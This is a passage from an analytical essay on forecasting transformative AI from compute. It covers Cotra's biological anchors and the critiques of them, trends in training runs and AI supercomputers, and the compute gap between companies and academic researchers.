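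The order of the two dates also affects what happens when AI arrives. Sandberg argued that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. In Moravec's ten-person scenario, that means ten machines at $10 million a year each. If the discoveries come later, the hardware will have continued to improve. If they came ten years after year 20 and costs kept halving yearly, each $100,000 workstation could run about 1,000 human-level AIs as soon as someone wrote the program. Sandberg concluded that people who expect slow progress in software should expect AI to arrive late and have sudden effects.

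## The compute used in the largest training runs

Hanson and Moravec disagreed about how long people would need to find the right program. In deep learning, researchers write a training procedure that uses data to set a large neural network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. This turned much of the search for the right program into a computation whose size can be measured. That computation is usually the obstacle for a developer, so forecasters began to state the hardware requirement as a total in FLOP and compare it with the largest training runs so far.

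The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than the computing power of supercomputers. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites an OpenAI finding that the training compute of the leading models grew at about the pace of Moore's law until 2012 and then doubled every 3.4 months until 2018. The faster growth began with AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which works out to a doubling roughly every five months between the two. This suggests that the 3.4-month pace had not lasted to 2020.

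### Calculating a training run

The total for a run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. For GPT-3, Lohn and Musser give a total of 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used Nvidia chips and did not say how many or for how long, but the formula shows what another machine would have needed. One of Google's TPU v3 units takes 57 hours at its advertised maximum to do a petaFLOPS-day, which makes its peak about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A thousand of them at 40% utilisation would have trained GPT-3 in 22 days:

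1,000 × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 1.87 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Half as many chips would have taken twice as long to reach the same total. Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would have needed just over a week at its Linpack speed, and the hundredth-fastest machine about two and a half years. A slow machine can therefore train a large model if it runs for long enough, and a forecast in FLOP/s leaves out this possibility.

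Outsiders can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Both methods depend on what the developer discloses.

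### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind, a 2020 draft report. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model. To answer, she needed to estimate how many FLOP training would take with 2020 algorithms and how many a rich developer could buy in each later year.

For the requirement she combined six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The definitions below follow a summary by Epoch AI.

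| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network that computes about as fast as a brain, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 20% |
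| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the time it matures. Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times higher, because she assumed that the algorithms of 2020 learned much less efficiently than a brain.

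For the neural-network anchors, she estimated from smaller networks how many training examples a brain-sized one would need, and multiplied:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This feedback is immediate when a network predicts the next word, but it might take months when a network learns to run a business. Lengthening the horizon from a second to an hour multiplies the compute required by 3,600, or nearly twelve doublings.

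The supply side also has three factors, as *Transformative AI and Compute* sets them out:

effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. To show that such gains were possible, she sketched how it could improve 144-fold over about 20 years: threefold from better transistors, sixfold from chips designed for deep learning, and eightfold from cheaper production. Production can get cheaper even after chips stop getting faster, because manufacturers can then sell one design for longer.

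*Transformative AI and Compute* reports that her spending projection starts at roughly $1 million, her estimate for the most expensive published run. Her ceiling was 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, compared with the roughly 0.5% of US GDP per year spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. One per cent of US GDP was then about $200 billion, so increased spending alone could double training compute more than 17 times.

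Better algorithms lower the compute requirement. In most of her scenarios, they halved it every two to three years, up to a maximum total reduction of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold. She modeled all three factors as S-curves that rise quickly and then flatten.

In Cotra's model, the probability that training a transformative AI system would be affordable was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Somebody would still have to build the system, but Cotra thought the median was useful anyway, because by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well have taken it or a cheaper one.

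In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her personal median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. Her forecast moved earlier because she used a less demanding definition of transformative AI, took short-horizon training more seriously, and had seen AI progress surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the need for enormous investments were reasons to expect a later date. Faster algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons for the change, although it turned out to be the 2020 model's largest error.

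### Does the brain fix the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that a brain shows how much computation one design uses, and that evolution arrived at that design under constraints engineers do not share. An AI that works differently could need a very different amount, depending on algorithms nobody has found yet. He also expected a change of paradigm too large to describe as a steady improvement in efficiency. Doubling the spending on existing engineering in 1900 would not have produced an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes were common by 1920. If the existing approach to AI would succeed only in the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find a better one first.

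Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. In particular, Cotra did not assume that modern deep learning would be the route to transformative AI. The correction is fair, but it makes the 2052 median harder to interpret. If the anchors describe one sufficient route, undiscovered routes that need less compute can only bring AI forward, and 2052 looks like a late estimate. It is a median only if those routes are about as likely as the anchors being too low, or as long delays between being able to afford the model and building it. The anchors contain no evidence about these relative likelihoods.

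In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem with how Cotra estimated the inefficiency of machine learning, in a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. She estimated that machine learning was about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but Cotra used the result as the requirement for 2020 and assumed it would fall from there. Had she started the same decline in 2000, with the requirement halving every two to three years, it would have been 100 to 1,000 times lower by 2020.

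Even without that problem, the anchors leave the requirement very uncertain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her combined distribution covers more than 20 powers of ten, and doubts that the report should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Twenty powers of ten are 66 doublings, more than the spread of brain estimates that AI Impacts collected. The range is wider because a total for training adds uncertainty about learning to uncertainty about the brain.

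### How the forecast has fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model with later data from Epoch AI. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the later data show 10.7-fold growth. She was close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but did not account for developers training for longer. Her largest error by far was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she expected.

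The effect on the date is large. Alexander puts the gap to be closed at about twelve powers of ten, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate for algorithms would already cut the wait to 13 years. (Cotra's own median was later than 22 years because growth slows in her model as spending nears its ceiling.)

She had warned that she had studied this component least. Her main source was the study that found the 16-month halving time for ImageNet, using AlexNet's score as the target. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since nobody can tune algorithms for a task that no model yet does. But matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later work found much faster gains on harder tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her for entering the rates for algorithms and prices as single values instead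 of ranges. That made the model too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast.

Alexander also reports that one update of a successor model, using Epoch's growth rates, predicts human-level AI in 2030, which he notes matches current opinion. But the new data cover only the supply of compute, so they do not show that Cotra's estimate of the compute required was right. Agreement with current opinion is weak evidence for the forecast.

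The lowest anchor, based on a human lifetime, may soon be tested. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times GPT-3's total and 500 times what a brain does in 32 years, so the raw lifetime figure was clearly not enough. Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸ halves every 3.5 years. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, one of them reached that falling figure in the second half of 2026. Since she gave this anchor only 5% weight, a failure at that level of compute would be only weak evidence against her model.

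The horizon anchors are harder to check. Alexander considers the shortest one ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours and are not yet transformative. This equates task length with Cotra's horizon, which concerns how soon feedback arrives in training. Models trained largely to predict the next token have learned to do such tasks, which seems to favour short-horizon training.

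Some forecasters have since based their estimates on measurements of AI instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the length of coding tasks that models complete to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection, but the forecaster must still guess how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete.

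### Machines built for training

The chips and seconds in the training formula depend on the machines developers can build. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They counted a system if it used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it opened. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. The table shows those trends, the leading machine of March 2025 (xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee) and the projection.

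| | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Projected leader, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| AI chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 9 GW |

Peak speed doubled every nine months, while the Linpack record has recently taken 31 months to double. Cost and power demand doubled about once a year. In 2019 the leader was Summit, which had 27,648 chips, cost about $200 million and needed 13 MW of power.

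More chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth in speed, at 1.6-fold a year each. But better chips also cost more, so this split is misleading for a forecast. After dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost, performance per dollar grew about 1.32-fold a year, which means it doubled every 2.5 years, the same rate Cotra had assumed. Growth in spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the doublings in speed. If budgets had stayed at their 2019 level, the leading machine would have doubled in speed every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

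Companies supplied the money, and their share of the total performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Governments had bought the earlier machines for science. Once large models became products, each success attracted investment for a bigger machine. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, so adding one missing system could noticeably change these shares. But the true shift is probably larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

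#### The record since 2025

Growth has since been faster than this trend. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. The record rose from 80,000 at a Google site in August 2024 to 200,000 at Colossus six months later. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put Colossus 2, its successor from the company now called SpaceXAI, at 1.5 million. If the record had doubled every nine months from March 2025, it would have reached about 930,000.

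Known building plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which would mean that the capacity of the largest site doubles every 11 months from now. A site of this size takes about two years to build, so most sites that could be the largest in early 2028 should already be under construction. This makes data centres unusually easy to forecast a year or two ahead. Before Colossus 2 was finished, Epoch predicted that it would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, close to the later estimate.

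Pilz and colleagues think power is the most likely obstacle to the 2030 projection. The projected 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any industrial site uses today. A different site leads when ranked by power. The computers at the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, or around 3,000 MW with cooling, which is roughly on the trend. Reaching 9 GW by 2030 would require tripling that capacity in two years. Developers may instead spread one training run over several sites, in which case the largest site's capacity would understate the size of the largest possible run.

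### Who no longer has to wait

Bostrom's forecasts included an access lag because the fastest machines belonged to people with other uses for them. A handful of companies now have no such lag, because they order the world's largest machines to train and run AI, and their own researchers are the first users. Some companies rent machines instead of owning them. For example, Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, which a competitor owns.

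Pilz and colleagues calculated, from run lengths and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Such machines also run experiments and serve customers, so a forecaster who assumes that the whole machine trains one model will overestimate the compute used in the largest training runs by about 3.3 doublings. For example, Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, nearly ten times the total used to train Grok 4, but that does not mean anyone has used it for a run of that size.

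Governments have fallen behind companies in computing power. Their leading AI machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies, so the ratio between the two doubled about every two years. In March 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. At the public sector's growth rate, matching Colossus would take a little over two years. Colossus 2 has about 34 times the capacity of El Capitan, so at the same rate anyone who still depends on El Capitan is five and a half years behind. The gap between countries is also wide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

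### How long the trend can last

Lohn and Musser argued at the start of 2022 that cost would soon limit the growth in training compute. They extended the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months and priced it at what Google charged for renting its chips. On that trend, training the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and more than US GDP in June 2026. Doubling compute per dollar every two years would delay the latter only until May 2027, because the trend multiplied compute more than elevenfold a year. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already done so.

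If the earlier trend had continued, the largest training run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the time of Grok 4, a thousand times the actual figure. Growth slowed to about fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, which is Epoch's estimate for frontier language models since 2020. GPT-3 had already used only a fifth of the compute that the earlier trend predicted.

Their practical conclusion has proved less accurate. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms and less on scale, and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the Higgs search had cost. Algorithms improved quickly, but compute kept growing too. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers experiments and serving customers as well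 as training, so it doesn't establish that any single run has cost as much as the Higgs search, but far more money was available than they supposed.

The argument still applies at the slower pace. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, which is tenfold in less than two years, and no budget can keep up with that for long. Chip supply is another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. The leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows because, as Epoch AI points out, they still use a minority of the world's AI compute. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

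Longer training runs have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would probably do better to wait and start with improved chips and algorithms. Epoch attributes a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, but its growth rates since 2020 imply a share closer to a fifth. Without longer runs, training compute would have grown 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and doubled every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2.

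### When training compute stops ranking models

Even a perfect forecast of the largest training run would now be less useful for predicting how capable the best model will be. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published either total. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 was probably not based on a substantially better pretrained model, meaning one that had learned more from predicting text. It takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

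Reinforcement learning is part of training, so its operations belong in the total. But the old relationship between the total and a model's ability came from runs that consisted almost entirely of pretraining. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning currently improves a model more than a FLOP of pretraining, ability can rise while the total falls. This may be temporary, because developers can expand reinforcement learning quickly while it is a small part of a run, but once it takes up most of the run, further growth again requires larger machines.

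The training total leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and can use more computation on a harder question. Since then the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Reasoning models also get more reinforcement learning, so these figures do not separate the effect of that training from the effect of computation at answering time. But a developer can now improve a model's answers by using more computation each time someone uses it, so the computation needed to run AI, which Cotra's model could mostly leave out, is again part of the hardware requirement.

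The measure has also become harder to observe. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, which was a year old. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not disclose their training compute, and there seem to be no reliable public estimates. When developers disclose too little, Epoch has sometimes inferred a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method is reasonable for judging whether a model passed a size threshold, but it assumes the relationship between compute and ability that a forecaster would want to test. For example, GPT-5 would appear to have used more compute than GPT-4.5 simply because it scores higher.

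## What university and independent researchers can use today

Most AI researchers do not work for the companies that own the largest machines. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large pretrained networks that other AI systems build on. About three-quarters of the papers had a senior author in academia. If Moravec was right that progress follows the typical researcher's computer, a forecaster needs to know what computers these researchers have.

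### The typical machine

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The most popular processors were Nvidia's RTX 3090 gaming card ($1,300), the A6000 ($4,800) and the A100 ($19,000), and only 10% of respondents had access to the newer H100. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the sample may not be representative. But Hao and colleagues also found a median of four chips in a much larger set of papers, some of them from companies. Their mean was 46 because a few projects used many more.

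Published figures probably understate what researchers use. Hao and colleagues compared papers with their first authors' accounts in 140 cases. Of those authors, 46% had used more chips than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments that were left out of the final paper.

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and calculated the 16-bit peak speed of the largest set of chips each paper mentioned. The median doubled every 16 months, from 91 teraflop/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the peak of four A100s. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of chips. Papers with industry authors tended to report more powerful hardware, so the median for universities alone is probably lower.

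By these figures, the typical research machine reached Moravec's estimate of the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, in about 2020, and has since passed Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 2020 date falls between 2015 and 2027, the dates that Moravec's own figures implied for researchers' machines. Human-level AI did not follow, nor had it followed when supercomputers reached the same speed.

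Training limits researchers much more than speed does. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academic hardware would take to train several well-known models from scratch. For each set of chips, they timed a few training steps using different ways of saving memory, then multiplied the shortest time per step by the number of steps in the original run. The table gives some of their results for Pythia, a family of openly documented language models.

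| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

These training times are shorter than many academics would have expected. Pythia's developers trained the one-billion-parameter model on 64 chips in three days, or 192 chip-days. Four A100s can train it in 18 days, or 72 chip-days, but would have taken 41 days without the tuning. Still, only 17% of the survey's respondents trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take four A100s about 20 years at 40% utilisation, even if the model fitted into their memory.

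### The gap in years

Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Four A100s are equivalent to about 1.26 H100s, so Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million times their capacity, a difference of 20.2 doublings. By comparison, the largest scientific computers had about 100 times the capacity of an AI researcher's machine in 1978 and about 3,000 times in 1997.

The number of years this represents depends on how fast researchers' hardware improves:

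| Growth rate applied to four A100s | Doubling time | Years to reach Colossus 2's present capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in language-processing papers, 2020–2025 | 16 months | 27 |
| Price-performance of AI chips, 2023–2025 | 21 months | 35 |
| Price-performance of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 30 months | 50 |

Research budgets keep growing in the first row and stay fixed in the other two. No row includes a date for catching up, because the largest site has been doubling in capacity every seven months. At that pace, the ratio doubles about once a year.

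The lag is shorter when measured backward from what researchers have now. The supercomputer record passed 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in about 2008, and the typical researcher had that much computing power by 2025, about 17 years later. Bostrom had allowed up to a decade for this lag. The supercomputer reached that speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which A100s perform much more slowly, so comparing both in 64-bit arithmetic would make the lag longer.

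No single researcher at a company can use all of Colossus 2 either. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware only five times as powerful as other teams', a gap of three or four years at the first two growth rates in the table. About 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. The fivefold figure probably understates the gap because companies do not publish all their work, but it describes the difference between individual researchers better than a ratio of a million does.

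### Who trains large models, and what everyone else studies

The term "compute divide" comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020). Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 conference papers and found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities increased their presence at major AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. They attributed the growing gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power.

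The divide is widest for the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues took 650 notable machine-learning models and looked at the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The trend has continued. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable models of any size and Epoch AI found none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

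Academics have largely moved to studying models that companies train. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers investigated or ran experiments on models of its type. Of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 49% were about running trained models, 36% about adapting them, and 13% about pretraining. The models most often used were Meta's Llama series, whose parameters anyone can download.

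This division of labour can delay understanding. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 to connect images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to the way it learned from matching and non-matching pairs. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that this method mattered less than they had thought. Researchers might have found this sooner if more laboratories had been able to run such experiments.

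More hardware does not make an academic paper much more influential. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of the computing power that Chen and colleagues counted, but only 27–32% of the citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking within its topic and year. This suggests that plenty of worthwhile research needs little computing power. It does not show that such research advances the most capable models, since a widely cited paper may survey those models' mistakes or introduce a test that other academics use.

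### Discoveries on small machines

AlexNet, one of the most important advances in deep learning, needed very little hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Four A100s running at 40% utilisation could repeat the computation in under 20 minutes.

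The second advance was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which a team mostly from Google published in 2017. The team trained all the models in its paper on one machine with eight P100 chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the machine ran at 85 teraflop/s and that all the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A typical academic researcher could now do that much computation in about a day.

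Barnett studied whether a legal limit on computing power would slow the discovery of better algorithms. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or their predecessors. For each, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take many chips. He found that a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

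Eight H100s are more than six times as powerful as the typical academic's four A100s, so that academic could have developed fewer of the innovations. Barnett gives hardware figures for 23 of them. Only eight fit within the 1,248 teraflop/s of four A100s, and the newest of those is from August 2022. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 in his catalogue used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP in total, which would take four A100s over four years. The other, a way of balancing the load between parts of a network, would take about two months.

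The compute used for each innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware has grown 2.1-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The speed of the hardware used in language-processing papers has grown more slowly, at 1.7-fold a year, but the difference is within the error of Barnett's estimate.

It is hard to say how much of this compute the discoveries required. Researchers at a company with thousands of chips have little reason to limit their use, and Barnett thinks they could often have managed with less. But his totals leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones, and closed models, whose developers often work at the largest scales. Only seven of the 36 innovations came from universities, and two of those seven used far more than ordinary academic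 hardware. The catalogue therefore shows that a small machine was often enough to demonstrate an idea, though perhaps not to find it.

### Gains that grow with scale

A good idea can also look unimpressive on a small machine. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed recent improvements from a small Transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other papers' estimates for changes they could not test kept the total below a hundredfold, compared with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

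They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. Language models make smaller prediction errors as training compute C increases, and above a floor that no model can get below, the error falls roughly as a power of C. Suppose that it falls as C⁻ᵃ with an old algorithm and as C⁻ᵇ with a new one, where b is larger than a. The compute that the new algorithm saves is then proportional to

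C^(1 − a/b)

so the saving keeps growing as the runs get larger. If a were three-quarters of b (an invented figure), a run 10,000 times as large would have ten times the saving.

Unlike most of the improvements, the Transformer gave a larger benefit at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the two curves to the typical notable model of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they considered. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

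The second change is good evidence that discovery itself can require large machines. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, but it allotted too little to text. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of their experiments. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022 with experiments that, by Barnett's estimate, took 10²³ FLOP, which would take four A100s more than six years.

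The Transformer is a less clear case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was already about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, so its inventors did not need a supercomputer to notice it. They also estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but that scale is tiny by current academic standards. Four A100s do that much in 20 seconds and can do 10²¹ FLOP in under a month. A university laboratory can therefore see many effects that would be invisible in the smallest experiments, though it cannot check whether they persist at the scale of Grok 4, whose training took 500,000 times as much compute as a run of 10²¹ FLOP.

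The estimate for 2023 also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's curve would therefore change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made the LSTM scale better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs, but suggests this may have happened because developers were scaling up at the time and looked for algorithms that suited large scale. If computing power had stayed scarce, researchers might have found more algorithms that helped small models. Barnett makes a similar point about caps. If this is right, gains at small scale have been small partly because developers were looking elsewhere, and academics may have more room for discovery than the historical record suggests. Nobody has tested this,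 and it would be difficult to test while most of the money goes to large models.

### Renting and sharing chips

Renting lets a researcher train a model quickly on a large machine instead of slowly on a small one. In March 2026, a one-year contract for H100s cost $2.35 per chip per hour. At that price, the chip time to train the one-billion-parameter Pythia model costs about $1,800, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version about $14,000. At the same price and 40% utilisation, GPT-3's compute would cost about half a million dollars and Grok 4's about $800 million. Short rentals usually cost more per hour, but an independent researcher with a modest grant can still train models that would take a typical academic machine months.

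Few academics rent computing power from cloud providers. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for it. For constant use, buying is cheaper than renting. In 2024, a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Shared academic machines are the main alternative. Australian universities and other research institutions have an average of 355 graphics processors per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). The National Research Platform, which pools machines from many American institutions, had over 1,400 graphics processors in spring 2025. They were busy only 21% of the time on average, and a reservation system for A100s raised this to 31%, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025). In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey,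 some respondents waited two or three days for a chip on their own clusters, and 41% of respondents could not run one job across several machines. Better scheduling could give researchers more computing power without new hardware.

The US government's main programme for AI researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which started as a pilot in 2024. The US National Science Foundation, which leads it, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million for an operations centre to make the programme permanent. The number of projects is a poor measure of the computing power provided, because a project may receive anything from a few chip-hours to a large allocation. Access is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-active universities used about three-quarters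 of the computing time on national academic machines between 2014 and 2023.

Switzerland has gone further. Khandelwal and colleagues checked a respondent's claim about a national initiative and found that it planned 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. That is about 8,000 times what a typical academic has, but less than a hundredth of Colossus 2. A researcher who could use the whole machine would be 7.2 doublings behind Colossus 2, or about ten years at the growth rate of hardware in language-processing papers.

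### Using a model and training one

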